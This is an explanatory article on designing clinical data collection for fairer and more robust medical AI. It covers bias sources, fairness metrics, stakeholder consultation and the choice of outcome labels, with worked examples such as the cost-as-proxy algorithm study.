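# Planning clinical data collection for fairer and more robust medical AI

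## What can be decided before clinical data are collected

Medical AI systems use patterns in the records of earlier patients to estimate something about a new patient, such as whether an X-ray shows an enlarged heart or how likely the patient is to die in intensive care. They often work better for some groups of patients than for others, or lose accuracy in a new hospital, partly because of how people collected those records. Pre-collection design covers every choice a team makes about a dataset before collecting the first record. The team decides whom to consult, what to measure, where to recruit, whom to recruit and in what numbers, and which metadata to keep. Metadata are facts about each record and how it was made, such as the patient's age or the model of scanner.

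A recent Spanish project met most of these choices at once. AI4HealthyAging set out to detect diseases of old age early enough to act on them, and ran from August 2021 to December 2024 by the dates in ITA's *AI4HEALTHYAGING*, a partner institute's project page. Capgemini led the 15 organisations, which shared a budget of 12.5 million euros, according to the Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *BSC participates in a consortium to detect early diseases caused by ageing* (2022). The studies covered cardiovascular disease, sarcopenia (loss of muscle with age), sleep disorders, Parkinson's disease, mental health, colorectal and prostate cancer, and hearing loss. One team had the job of looking for bias in the data collection itself. Arias-Duart, Cardello and Cortés (2025), in *Bias by Design?*, describe what that team found through interviews with stakeholders and a limited analysis of the metadata.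 Most participants lived in cities, because the hospitals were there. One study drew its patients from a private hospital, and the healthy comparison groups tended to be younger than the patients. The advice that came out of this is short:

- Plan the collection with a diverse, interdisciplinary group.
- Decide from the existing literature when to record and analyse data separately by characteristics such as sex and gender, since doing so can sharpen a prediction or reinforce a stereotype.
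- Write inclusion and exclusion criteria that are specific but loose enough to keep the sample varied and to allow a proper comparison group.
- Consider a test set that covers combinations of characteristics, such as age together with sex.
- Choose a sample size that the team can recruit and retain. Some protocols in the project proved too demanding for participants, and the researchers had to shorten them.
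- Check that label categories are clear and consistent, and have more than one professional assign the clinical ones.
- Compare the equipment used in collection with the equipment at the place where the model will work.

Arias-Duart and colleagues suggest that these measures could have reduced the biases they saw, but they did not test the measures or compare models built on data collected with and without them. The list is therefore informed judgement from one project, and evidence that any given measure works has to come from elsewhere.

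### Bias, performance gaps and robustness

Bias has no agreed definition in this field, but the definitions that Arias-Duart and colleagues compared have in common a systematic error or preference, in the data or in the system, that leaves some patients worse off. A performance gap, which is easier to define, is the difference between subgroups on a stated measure of a model's accuracy. A subgroup is a set of patients who share a recorded characteristic such as sex, age band, ethnicity, hospital or device.

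Breaking down performance by recorded attributes can miss the patients a model serves worst. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, studied the detection of enlarged hearts in a collection of 223,228 chest X-rays. Accuracy ranged from 0.80 to 0.94 across groups defined by the metadata, but from 0.61 to 0.90 across groups that an algorithm found by searching for poor performance.

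Robustness is how well a model keeps its accuracy in hospitals, on devices and for populations that did not supply its training data. The usual threat is distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the data the model is used on. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies and found that only 27 had tested their model on data from a centre that contributed nothing to training. Accuracy on data from these outside centres fell by a median of 6.4 percentage points.

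*A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) sorts sources of bias by the stage at which they arise, and Arias-Duart and colleagues use three of its categories. Historical bias exists in the world before anyone records it, so even perfect sampling and measurement would preserve it. For example, women in pain have received less effective relief and fewer opioid prescriptions than men, and a model trained on entirely accurate prescription records would learn to keep undertreating them.

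The choice of patients introduces representation bias when the data include too few people from some part of the population the model will serve. Data collected only at city hospitals, for example, will include too few rural patients. Even a perfectly representative sample can have this problem, because a group that makes up 5% of the population will make up only 5% of the sample, which may be too few patients for the model to learn from.

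Measurement bias arises when a dataset records a proxy for what we want to measure, and the proxy is less accurate for some groups. The label, which is the recorded answer a model learns to reproduce, is often a proxy, such as the cost of care in place of the severity of illness. A recorded diagnosis is also a proxy for having the condition. It is less accurate for women when the main symptom is self-reported pain, because doctors more often miss the condition in women or mistake it for another.

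These categories overlap, and one dataset can fall into all of them. Telling them apart still matters because a remedy that works for one may do nothing for another. Suresh and Guttag illustrate this with two hypothetical engineers. One finds that her smile detector misses more smiles in women, and she reduces the problem by collecting more pictures of women. Her colleague tries the same remedy on a model that predicts which job candidates are suitable. It doesn't help, because the model learns from people's ratings of past candidates, and those ratings are skewed against women. Similarly, if a hospital's doctors tend to overlook a disease in women, recruiting more women will not correct the skew in their diagnoses.

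### Why the measure has to be named in advance

Whether a gap exists at all can depend on the measure. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the model leaves alone. Both depend on a cut-off, the risk above which the model raises a flag. The AUC (area under the curve) needs no cut-off. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Take an invented model that gives each patient a risk in percent and flags anyone at 50% or more:

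| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Risks given to five patients with the condition | 90, 80, 70, 60, 40 | 75, 65, 55, 45, 25 |
| Risks given to five patients without it | 45, 35, 30, 30, 20 | 30, 20, 15, 15, 5 |
| AUC (pairs in the right order) | 24 of 25 = 0.96 | 24 of 25 = 0.96 |
| Specificity | 5 of 5 = 100% | 5 of 5 = 100% |
| Sensitivity | 4 of 5 = 80% | 3 of 5 = 60% |
| Average predicted risk | 50% | 35% |
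| Patients who have the condition | 50% | 50% |

Every score in group B is 15 points lower than its counterpart in group A. The shift doesn't change the order of patients within the group, so the AUC is the same, but it puts one more ill patient below the cut-off, and the model misses twice as many cases in group B. A calibration check would have caught this. A model is calibrated when its predicted risks match observed frequencies, so that about 20% of patients given a 20% risk have the outcome. In group B, the model predicts an average risk of 35%, but 50% of patients have the outcome.

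*Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI* (Matos, Van Calster et al., 2025) found 62 fairness measures in 41 studies. It recommends comparing AUCs across groups only if calibration is compared too. A few of the other measures come up very often. Equal opportunity requires the same sensitivity in every group. Equalized odds also requires the same rate of false alarms among healthy patients. Predictive parity requires flags to be correct equally often in each group. Demographic parity requires the model to flag the same share of each group, even if their true rates of disease differ.

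Ordinarily, no model can satisfy all of these criteria. Suppose a model flags 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones in both groups, which meets equalized odds. If half of group A has the condition, 100 patients yield 40 correct flags and 10 false alarms, so 80% of flags are correct. If a fifth of group B has it, 100 patients yield 16 correct flags and 16 false alarms, so half of flags are correct. The model therefore fails predictive parity. Calibration and equal error rates also conflict unless the model is perfect or the condition is equally common in every group.

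Someone therefore has to choose a measure, based on what the model is for. *What makes clinical machine learning fair?* treats sensitivity as the ethically more appropriate measure for an alarm system, because a missed case was life-threatening. *Deep learning-based prediction of one-year mortality in Finland* uses the AUC, since any single cut-off would have been arbitrary, and suggests that equal AUCs could stand for equalized odds at every cut-off. The invented table is a counterexample to that suggestion. The AUC condenses performance over all cut-offs into one number, so a model can have the same AUC for two groups but perform differently for them at the cut-off a clinic uses.

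Matos and colleagues also recommend that teams focus less on exact equality and more on a minimum acceptable performance for every group. A drop in AUC from 0.90 to 0.80 may mean something quite different in the clinic than a drop from 0.70 to 0.60, although the gap is the same size.

It is better to choose a fairness measure before collecting data, because the measure determines whom to enrol. For example, only patients with the condition count towards sensitivity, so comparing sensitivity across subgroups requires enough ill patients in each one. A large total enrolment does not make up for a subgroup with only six ill patients. *KAISEN* (2026), an auditing tool for clinical risk models, reports competing measures side by side and leaves each hospital to judge which violations are unacceptable. This approach suits a finished model better than a planned data collection. Choosing in advance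 also prevents a team from picking whichever measure makes its model look best after seeing the results.

### Where a gap comes from: noise, variance and misfit

Once a team has chosen its measure, it needs to know what causes gaps between groups on that measure. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) split a model's error in each group into parts with different causes.

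Noise is the error that even the best possible model would make with the variables it receives, because patients who look identical in the records turn out differently. Variance is error from the luck of the draw: another sample of the same size would have produced a somewhat different model, and the fewer patients a group contributes, the more its predictions tend to swing. Misfit is error from a type of model that cannot follow the pattern in that group, like a straight line laid over a curve. (Chen and colleagues call this last part bias, in the statistician's sense. "Misfit" keeps it apart from the biases of Suresh and Guttag.) The gap between groups A and B is then the sum of the differences, with its sign ignored:

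$$\text{gap} = \left| (\text{noise}_A - \text{noise}_B) + (\text{misfit}_A - \text{misfit}_B) + (\text{variance}_A - \text{variance}_B) \right|$$

The parts add up this simply when the error is a squared difference. For right-or-wrong predictions, the noise and variance terms are weighted in the sum, because an unstable prediction is sometimes correct by luck.

In a hypothetical example, the error is 10 points in group A (6 from noise, 2 from misfit and 2 from variance) and 19 points in group B (8, 2 and 9). Variance accounts for 7 points of the 9-point gap, and enrolling more patients from group B could remove them. The other 2 points come from noise, which more recruitment cannot reduce.

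More patients from the group reduce variance, better or additional measurements reduce noise, and a different model, usually a more flexible one, reduces misfit. Chen and colleagues also prove that if noise differs between groups, no model can be expected to close the gap without further information unless it predicts worse than it could for some patients. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* (Petersen, Holm and colleagues, 2023) applies this scheme to medicine. In frontal chest X-rays, for example, breast tissue obscures part of the image, which may explain why some lung conditions are harder to detect in women even for a model trained only on women. A team facing that problem needs another X-ray view or another test.

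To find out which part dominates, Chen and colleagues train the model on larger and larger portions of the data and plot the error in each group. The error that disappears as data are added is largely variance, and what remains once the curve levels off is noise or misfit. When they predicted who earns a high income from US census records, the gap between men and women in the share of high earners the model missed shrank by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. Their fitted curves predict that a gap of about 4 percentage points would remain even with unlimited data of the same kind.

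Their medical example, which predicted deaths in intensive care from the notes of 25,879 adults at one Boston hospital, gave less clear results. Hispanic patients had the lowest error, although they made up only 3.4% of the sample and White patients made up 70.8%. Some differences between groups narrowed with more data. Among cancer patients, the error still ranged from 0.12 to 0.30 across ethnic groups, so a team could look there for a missing variable or collect more cases of cancer.

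To use this scheme, a team that has not begun collecting data must borrow a curve from a pilot or a similar dataset. Noise and misfit are also hard to estimate separately. Advice to collect more patients also leaves open which patients to add. In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026), a study of two intensive-care databases, adding records simply to raise a group's share, or because they resembled the existing data, did not reliably improve results for that group.

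The decomposition is only as reliable as the labels, and its largest omission is historical bias in them, which Chen and colleagues exclude from their analysis. Petersen and colleagues explain that if doctors systematically underdiagnose a group and the test data contain the same mistakes, testing won't reveal the model's error.

### The order of the decisions

Some of these decisions depend on others, which suggests an order for making them. The intended use comes first, agreed with the people the system will affect, because it determines the subgroups, the performance measure and the minimum performance. The outcome, the label and the instruments come next, since any faults in them will affect every later record. Sites and eligibility rules should be chosen only after that, followed by the number of patients per subgroup and the recruitment targets needed to reach it. The metadata list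 has to be ready before the first patient arrives, because a characteristic that nobody recorded cannot define a subgroup later. Outside reviewers should see the protocol while it is still easy to change. The choice of model, the main remedy for misfit, can mostly wait until the data have been collected.

Many teams never get to make all these decisions. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness*, examined 467 papers, and every one used retrospective data, meaning records that already existed. Two thirds (308) used only public datasets. Those are papers about fairness, so they are an imperfect guide to what hospitals do, but they come from researchers with more reason than most to care how data were gathered. For a team in that position some decisions are closed and others are not:

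| Decision | What it acts on | What remains open when reusing records |
|---|---|---|
| Use, subgroups and measure | The definition of the gap | Everything |
| Outcome and label | Label error | Choice among recorded outcomes; fresh labels for a sample |
| Instruments and variables | Noise | Choice of which sources and devices to include |
| Sites, eligibility, comparison groups | Representation, robustness | Choice of databases and exclusion rules |
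| Number of patients per subgroup | Variance | Only what the records hold, unless the team enrols more |
| Recruitment | Variance, representation | A small new collection for the thinnest groups |
| Metadata | Whether anyone can see the gap | Linkage to other records |
| Protocol review | All of these | Review of the analysis plan |

Linking existing records to other datasets can fill some of the gaps in them. Matos and colleagues describe a team that linked an intensive-care database to community-level data on social conditions and found more false alarms among patients from communities with lower incomes or less schooling. But linkage cannot recover the result of a test that nobody ordered or add patients who never reached the hospital. Before training a model, a team reusing records should therefore count the patients with the condition in each subgroup. If a subgroup has only a few dozen,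 the team can enrol more, restrict the model's stated use to the patients it can serve, or not build the model.

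## Consulting patients, clinicians and future users

A data team cannot settle a model's intended use well on its own. Patients know which results matter to them and which study visits they would refuse, and nurses know what the hospital's records omit. Consultation means asking such people about the design of the collection, in four steps:

1. List whom the model will score, who will act on its scores and who might be missing from the data.
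2. Choose how to reach people from each group.
3. Meet them while the outcome, the eligibility rules and the length of visits can still change.
4. Write down each request and what the team did about it.

### Whom to list

AI projects tend to consult the people who use a system or supply its data more often than the people it makes decisions about. *RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025) examined 37 projects from health and other fields that had involved outsiders. Twenty-four involved people who would use the system, 23 involved people who supplied or labelled its data, and only 14 involved people about whom the system would make decisions. One team building a tool for healthcare workers left patients out because they were hard to engage and had only an indirect link to the tool. Kim and colleagues chose the projects to show a variety of practice, so the counts don't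 show how common each kind of involvement is across the field.

Teams can also consult too few kinds of clinician. Rambach, Gleim and colleagues (2026), in *Participatory Design of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, reviewed 37 studies that involved clinical staff. Nearly all included physicians, many included nurses, and few included therapists. Nurses watch patients continuously and notice changes in behaviour or daily functioning that hospital records often don't hold in a usable form. A team that asks only doctors may never learn that these changes should be recorded, and their effects will then look like noise in the data.

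People who might be missing from the data are the hardest to list because they seldom come to the hospital. In the Spanish project on diseases of ageing, they would have included rural patients.

### Finding people, and whom the usual routes miss

Of the 37 projects that Kim and colleagues examined, 22 recruited through organisations such as charities, advocacy groups and employers. Seventeen advertised through social media, posters or mailing lists, ten used personal contacts and six recruited at events. Some combined several routes. Every route misses some people. For example, a patients' association can introduce a team to its members, but not to people who have the disease and don't know it, and a diagnostic model needs to work for them too.

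Kim and colleagues also interviewed five researchers, all of whom relied heavily on their own networks. Contacts are more likely to agree, but one interviewee warned that a team that stays within its network is "just talking to the same people with the same interests". Cold approaches can reach people outside the network, but they often fail. A colleague of another interviewee emailed dozens of local non-profits without gaining a single collaboration. A third researcher left out a whole group because ethics review and other logistics might have added years, but regretted it. This researcher thought even a small, biased sample would have been better than none.

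Patients can be hard to recruit even inside a hospital. *Exploring Stakeholder Requirements to Enable the Research and Development of Artificial Intelligence* (Weinert, Klass and colleagues, 2022) describes the German pAItient project, which set out to give AI developers controlled access to anonymised patient data at Heidelberg University Hospital. The team wanted to know what researchers, companies, doctors and patients would require of such a service. Staff approached patients in several departments and handed out leaflets, but patients were especially difficult to recruit. The team suspected that AI was too complex a topic to attract much interest. It redesigned the leaflets, introduced a small payment, and varied the staff, departments and times of day. Recruitment remained difficult, and the team had to end it in summer 2022 to keep to the project's timetable.

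Those changes were all to the invitation. The interview remained a video call in German or English, and only adults with a chronic disease or at least three recent healthcare visits could take part. Nobody knows whether a different format would have worked better, but a consultation's own eligibility rules can exclude the same people as the study's rules.

A Canadian team recruited participants for a workshop on diabetes prediction through the patient and family partners unit of a large hospital system (Abejirinde, Itanyi and colleagues, 2025, *Principles and Practices of Community Engagement in AI for Population Health*). The team held three briefing sessions beforehand, paid each patient, carer and community representative 150 Canadian dollars, and covered travel. Six patients and carers came. The two projects differ in too many ways to show which step helped, but other teams can copy all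 of these steps if they budget for them at the start.

Kim and colleagues found that only 17 of their 37 projects had documented how they recruited every group. They recommend recording refusals and unanswered invitations too, since these show which communities are missing and sometimes why.

### Meeting while the design can still change

The Canadian workshop took place after the team had built and validated its two models from routine administrative records. Participants could influence how the health service would use the models, but not which outcome the models predicted or which patients' data they were trained on. Such late involvement is common. In the studies that Rambach and colleagues reviewed, involvement was usually limited to a single phase, most often the design or evaluation of the software. By the time clinicians are testing a system, its goals are already settled.

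Consultation can change which outcome a team chooses to predict. *A systematic review of machine learning-based prognostic models for acute pancreatitis* gives an example in which most modellers would try to predict how severe the disease will become. Emergency staff, who are short of beds, may find a prediction of length of stay more useful, and patients may care more about how long they will be disabled. Disability lasts beyond discharge, so a team that chooses to predict it has to follow people up at home, which changes the budget and the visit schedule.

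Eligibility rules and visits deserve the same scrutiny. The team can read each exclusion rule aloud and ask whom it would exclude. It can also take a few patients through a complete visit and time it. Such a rehearsal might have spared the Spanish researchers having to shorten their protocols.

Teams may do best to start consulting before they have funding, because a budget drawn up without it may not cover longer follow-up or patients' transport. *A novel framework for operationalising patient and public involvement* describes a project on AI-based exercise prescriptions that involved patients while the researchers were still designing the grant application. Consultation may also need its own ethics approval. The Heidelberg team needed it, whereas a Canadian ethics board decided that the workshop did not count as research on human participants. A team should ask early whether it needs approval,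 so that it can finish consulting before it submits the main protocol.

### Turning requests into requirements

A concern raised in consultation affects a dataset only if someone turns it into an instruction. For *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 people who build AI systems, a few of them in healthcare, about how they do this. Ten looked for imbalances in their data and wrote requirements to correct them, while two started from definitions that stakeholders or experts had given them. A team planning data collection has little or no data to inspect, so it has to start from such definitions.

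The practitioners mostly named developers, domain experts, managers, testers and clients as the people who interpret fairness requirements. Ten of the 26 also said these requirements were not officially documented, and one explained that everything passed through internal meetings. In such a project, a patient's request can be lost without anyone deciding to reject it.

A log prevents that. The invented one below is for a model that predicts falls among older people at home:

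| Request | Who made it | Decision | Change to the protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about falls by phone every month, because people who live alone often don't report them | Patients' association | Accepted | Phone calls supplement hospital records |
| Record whether the patient lives alone | District nurse | Accepted | New variable, and a minimum sensitivity for this subgroup |
| Halve the three-hour visit | Two carers | Accepted in part | The balance test moves to the patient's home |
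| Admit people with memory problems | Patients' association | Refused | None: the team has no staff trained to obtain their consent, so the model's stated use will exclude them |

The first two requests both address the fear that the model will overlook people who live alone. One improves the label, and the other lets the team measure the performance gap. The refusal is just as useful to readers of the protocol, because it shows them a limitation of the model that the team knew about and accepted.

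### Four forms of consultation

Interviews are the simplest form of consultation. They are good for finding things the team had not thought of, but the interviewee has no say in what happens next.

A community advisory board is a standing group that comments on plans as they develop. Farmer, Osei Baah and colleagues (2022), in *Use of a community advisory board to build equitable algorithms*, planned a board of 25 community members and 25 investigators for HoPeNET, a project in Washington, D.C. on the barriers that keep African Americans out of clinical trials. The two groups would first hold separate workshops, so that differences in power did not silence anyone, and then a joint one. After training, the board would meet bimonthly for two hours over a year and advise visiting researchers on their studies. Trained members from each group would lead the meetings. If "bimonthly" means every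 two months, that is 12 hours per member and 600 hours in all, not counting training. The paper reports no results, so it is not evidence that the board worked. Boards can be much smaller, such as the 11-member board of AI-READI, an American project collecting diabetes data.

In a Delphi panel, experts answer surveys anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and then rate statements to find out where they agree. Nichol, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Ethics of Autonomous AI Clinical Trials*, ran one over six months on trials of AI that works without a specialist's oversight. They invited 24 experts, and 14 joined, unpaid, including two patient advocates. Two rounds of surveys and a meeting led to nine recommendations. One is to decide before a trial what difference in performance between subgroups would require changing the tool or not using it. Delphi panels suit general standards,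 such as the STANDING Together recommendations on documenting health datasets, which also came out of a Delphi process, but they are a poor way to find out whether patients at one clinic can manage a three-hour visit.

Shared decision rights give outsiders a vote or a veto. Abejirinde and colleagues use a scale of public participation that runs from informing people, through consulting, involving and collaborating with them, to empowering them. Empowering means that the community leads in setting priorities and making decisions. Any of the other three forms can rank low on this scale if the team is free to ignore the result.

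| Form | Cost | Decisions it can best alter | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | Low: about an hour each; Kim and colleagues paid 50 dollars | Outcome, variables, visit length | The team alone interprets the answers |
| Advisory board | High: training, and meetings over a year or more | Eligibility, recruitment, visits, and changes once collection has begun | Members may grow less like the people they represent |
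| Delphi panel | Moderate: months of expert time | Subgroups, performance measures, minimum standards | Few patients; little local knowledge |
| Shared decision rights | Highest: pay for partners' staff, slower decisions, possible refusal | All of them, including whether to collect | Needs a partner with the capacity and authority to decide |

A team with little money could interview widely at first and then keep a few of the interviewees as a board. The interviews would help the team find out what to ask, and the board could check how the team used the answers.

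### Community control over data

The consultation described so far concerns decisions made before collection, but data can be reused after the study ends. A consent form gives each patient a say over their own record, but it doesn't give anyone a say over later uses that affect the whole group, such as publishing a finding that a small community has a high rate of a stigmatised disease.

The Global Indigenous Data Alliance released the CARE principles for Indigenous data governance in 2019. Collective benefit means that Indigenous peoples should gain from the use of their data, and authority to control means that they have the right to govern it. Responsibility means that those who hold the data must show how its use supports the people it came from. Ethics means that those people's rights and wellbeing come first at every stage.

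Applying these principles means settling several terms before the first patient enrols: who stores the data, who approves each new use, what happens to existing copies if the community withdraws, and who sees results about the community before publication. *Addressing Health Disparities through Community Engagement in Artificial Intelligence-Driven Prevention Science*, which draws on work with American Indian, Hispanic and Native Hawaiian communities, recommends adapting the form of engagement to each place, so one set of terms is unlikely to suit every community.

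Community control can make robustness harder to check, because a community can refuse to let outside researchers test a model on its data. If the community agrees, one compromise is to run their model where the data are stored and release only the results.

### Signs of a consultation that changed nothing

Rambach and colleagues warn of tokenism, in which participants formally take part but have little influence, and of teams that use feedback to justify decisions they have already made. Someone judging a plan can look for three signs of these problems.

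The date of the first consultation meeting is the easiest thing to check. If it came after ethics approval, any change to the outcome or the eligibility rules would have meant going back to the ethics committee, so the team had a strong reason to accept only small requests.

One patient cannot represent a group that differs in age, language and severity of illness, and a single patient among a dozen professionals may not say much. At the Canadian workshop, 15 of the 30 people present belonged to the project team or its funder, though the organisers used silent note-taking and individual ranking to balance contributions. One study in Rambach and colleagues' review held separate sessions for physicians and nurses to reduce the effect of hierarchy.

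The last sign is the lack of any recorded change to the protocol. *Prediction of Oswestry Disability Index and Numeric Rating Scale scores*, on a Norwegian model of recovery after spine surgery, does better than most in two respects. The team discussed the study's design with representatives of a patients' association, and compared the model's errors by sex, age, education and native language. But the statement on patient involvement mentions no resulting change, and the team published no protocol in advance, so a reader cannot tell how much, if at all, the discussion changed the design.

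### Whether consultation narrows performance gaps

No published study appears to have measured whether consulting people reduces a model's performance gap. Rambach and colleagues report other benefits, such as software that fits better into clinical work and clearer explanations of its output. In most of the studies they reviewed, nobody explicitly discussed fairness or bias with the participants.

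The argument that consultation improves outcomes is indirect. A nurse may suggest a variable that reduces noise for one subgroup, or a patient may object to a rule that would have kept that subgroup small. Consultation could also widen a gap between subgroups if the people who attend are better connected and the team adjusts the study to suit them. A log of the suggestions and resulting changes lets the team test part of this with little extra work. For example, if the nurse's variable went into the protocol, the team can later train the model with and without it and compare the gap.

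The argument from consent and legitimacy doesn't depend on that result. Patients give their time and their records, and other patients will live with the model's decisions, so both have a claim to influence the design even if this doesn't change the model's accuracy. Weinert and colleagues cite some evidence of what they would ask for, a review that found widespread public support for sharing health data for research, on conditions that included confidentiality and data security. The main objection is that six people at a workshop have no authority to consent on behalf of thousands. This is a good reason to work with organisations that answer to their members, and to keep asking each patient for consent individually. A team also can't use the consultation as evidence that its model works equally well for different patients, because only comparing the model's results across subgroups can show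 that.

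## Choosing the outcome, the labels and the instruments

Patients and clinicians can tell a team what they want a model to predict, but the team still has to decide which recorded quantity will count as that outcome, who will label each patient, and which devices will take the measurements. These choices come before recruitment because enrolling more people cannot correct a bad one. A larger dataset reduces variance, but if it records the wrong quantity, the model only learns to predict that quantity more precisely.

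### Cost in place of illness

The best-known example comes from the United States, where health systems use commercial software to choose patients with complex needs for programmes that provide extra nursing and appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the largest, using the 2013 to 2015 records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of an academic hospital.

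The software used a patient's insurance claims from one year, excluding race, to predict the cost of their care the following year. A score above the 97th percentile automatically put the patient forward for the programme. A score above the 55th prompted the patient's doctor to consider the programme for them.

The model worked as a predictor of cost. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059, so a calibration check against costs would have found little wrong. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score, with more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

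Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues point to several likely reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments because of transport, jobs or childcare, lower trust in the health system, and differences in how doctors treat Black patients. Whatever the reasons, a model that predicts cost accurately will rate Black patients as healthier than equally ill White patients.

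The study's most quoted figures are that Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the threshold and would have made up 46.5% without the bias. The second number comes from a simulation, in which the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. They tested a change of target separately, by training three new models in the same way on different outcomes:

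| Outcome the model learned to predict | Black share of the top 3% of scores | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group, with the same patients, variables and training method. The drawback, also shown in the table, is that the patients chosen for their illnesses accounted for less of the spending. Cost is a biased proxy when the aim is to find the people who need help, but it is the actual outcome of interest for an insurer that only wants to forecast its bills.

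The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. It then worked with the researchers on a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the number of excess chronic conditions among Black patients at equal scores fell from 48,772 to 7,758, a drop of 84%. These counts include only diagnosed conditions, so if doctors underdiagnose Black patients, the true difference was larger than the researchers measured.

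### Reported pain in place of a radiographic grade

Two members of the same team and other researchers published a study of knee osteoarthritis in 2021. Black patients with this disease report more pain than other patients. Doctors usually judge the severity of the disease by giving the X-ray a Kellgren–Lawrence grade, which explains little of the difference in pain. The extra pain may come from outside the knee, for example from stress. Or the grade may miss something in the knee, which is plausible because researchers developed it decades ago on White British patients.

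To tell these apart, the team trained a neural network on 25,049 X-rays from 2,877 patients to predict the pain score that patients had reported for the knee shown. They did not use the radiologist's grade in training. They then tested the model on 11,320 X-rays from 1,295 other patients. The model's only input was the image, so it could predict pain only from what was visible there.

Black patients' pain was 10.6 points worse on the questionnaire's scale. Among patients with the same Kellgren–Lawrence grade, the difference was 9.7 points, so the grade accounted for 9% of it. Among patients with the same model score, the difference was 6.1 points, so the model accounted for 43%. The model also explained more of the pain differences by income (32% against 16%) and education (30% against 8%) than the grade did. Much of the pain that the grade did not explain therefore had a cause visible in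 the knee.

The researchers also retrained the model without any Black patients. It still explained 2.3 times as much of the racial difference as the grade did, while models trained on racially mixed samples of the same size explained 4.9 times as much on average. Replacing the grade therefore helped even when the training data included no Black patients, and including them roughly doubled the share of the difference explained.

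The grade affects treatment as well as research. The team simulated a rule that considers patients for knee replacement if they have both severe pain and severe disease on the X-ray. When the model's score replaced the grade, the share of Black patients' knees that qualified rose from 11% to 22%. The team did not observe real surgical decisions, so nobody knows whether those patients would have benefited from an operation. The model explained only 16% of the variation in pain between patients, compared with 10% for the grade, and the researchers could not say which features of the knee it was using.

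This was possible because the organisers of the original data collection had asked patients about pain in each knee separately and kept the answers alongside the radiologists' grades. With only the grades, a team could not have discovered that they were inadequate.

### Checking a proxy before adopting it

The practice both studies recommend has spread slowly. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* (Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 studies, published up to November 2022, that tried to reduce bias, mostly racial, in clinical models. Only three changed the outcome, and two of those were the cost and knee studies. The rest mostly adjusted the data, the training or the finished model. Most reported success, but none tested its remedy in a working clinic.

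*Considerations for addressing bias in artificial intelligence for health equity* (Abràmoff, Tarver and colleagues, 2023) describes the case where cost stood in for illness as a mismatch between a system's stated goal and the goal it achieved. A team can check for this mismatch at the planning stage by writing the stated goal in ordinary words beside the exact definition of the data field, then listing everything that has to happen to a patient before the field records the truth. If any of those steps is harder for one subgroup, the field will understate that subgroup's illness.

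| Recorded outcome | What has to happen first | A more direct measure to add |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of care | The patient reaches a clinic, and someone orders and bills for treatment | Blood pressure and blood tests for everyone |
| Recorded diagnosis | The patient mentions the symptom, and the doctor suspects the disease and tests for it | The same test for a sample of patients, whatever the doctor suspected |
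| Return to hospital within 30 days | The patient is able to travel, and goes back to the same hospital | A phone call on day 30 |
| Severity grade on an image | The grading scale covers the features that matter in this patient | The patient's own account of symptoms |

Direct measures cost money and lengthen visits, so few teams can collect them from everyone. A pilot or a random subsample is enough to test the proxy. The team can use the test that revealed the problem with the cost model, which compares the direct measure across subgroups among patients with the same proxy value. If one subgroup is consistently sicker at the same value, the team should change the outcome while it still can.

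The direct measure needs as much scrutiny as the proxy. Patients' reports of pain suited the knee study because it was about pain, but people differ in how readily they report pain, and a model also given their language or postcode might have learned those differences. Every outcome has such problems, which is a reason to record two with different weaknesses.

### What a model learns from missed diagnoses

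Even a well-chosen outcome can go wrong when people assign it. Suppose that in each of two groups 400 patients have the same symptoms, and that half of them have the disease. Doctors miss 5% of the true cases in group A and 20% in group B, and they never diagnose a healthy patient by mistake. The invented records then look like this:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with these symptoms | 400 | 400 |
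| Patients who have the disease | 200 | 200 |
| Cases the doctors miss | 10 | 40 |
| Cases in the records | 190 | 160 |
| True risk | 50% | 50% |
| Risk that a model learns from the records | 47.5% | 40% |

A model that can tell the groups apart will predict a lower risk for patients in group B than for patients in group A with the same symptoms. If the clinic follows up everyone with a predicted risk of 45% or more, it will follow up all 400 patients in group A and none in group B. With a cut-off of 35%, it would follow up everyone in both groups, so the harm depends on the cut-off the clinic chooses.

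Enrolling ten times as many patients would give 1,900 recorded cases out of 4,000 in group A and 1,600 out of 4,000 in group B. The model would still learn risks of 47.5% and 40%, and the team would be more confident in them. The model would also appear perfectly calibrated against records from the same doctors, since it predicts 40% for group B and 40% of those patients have a recorded diagnosis.

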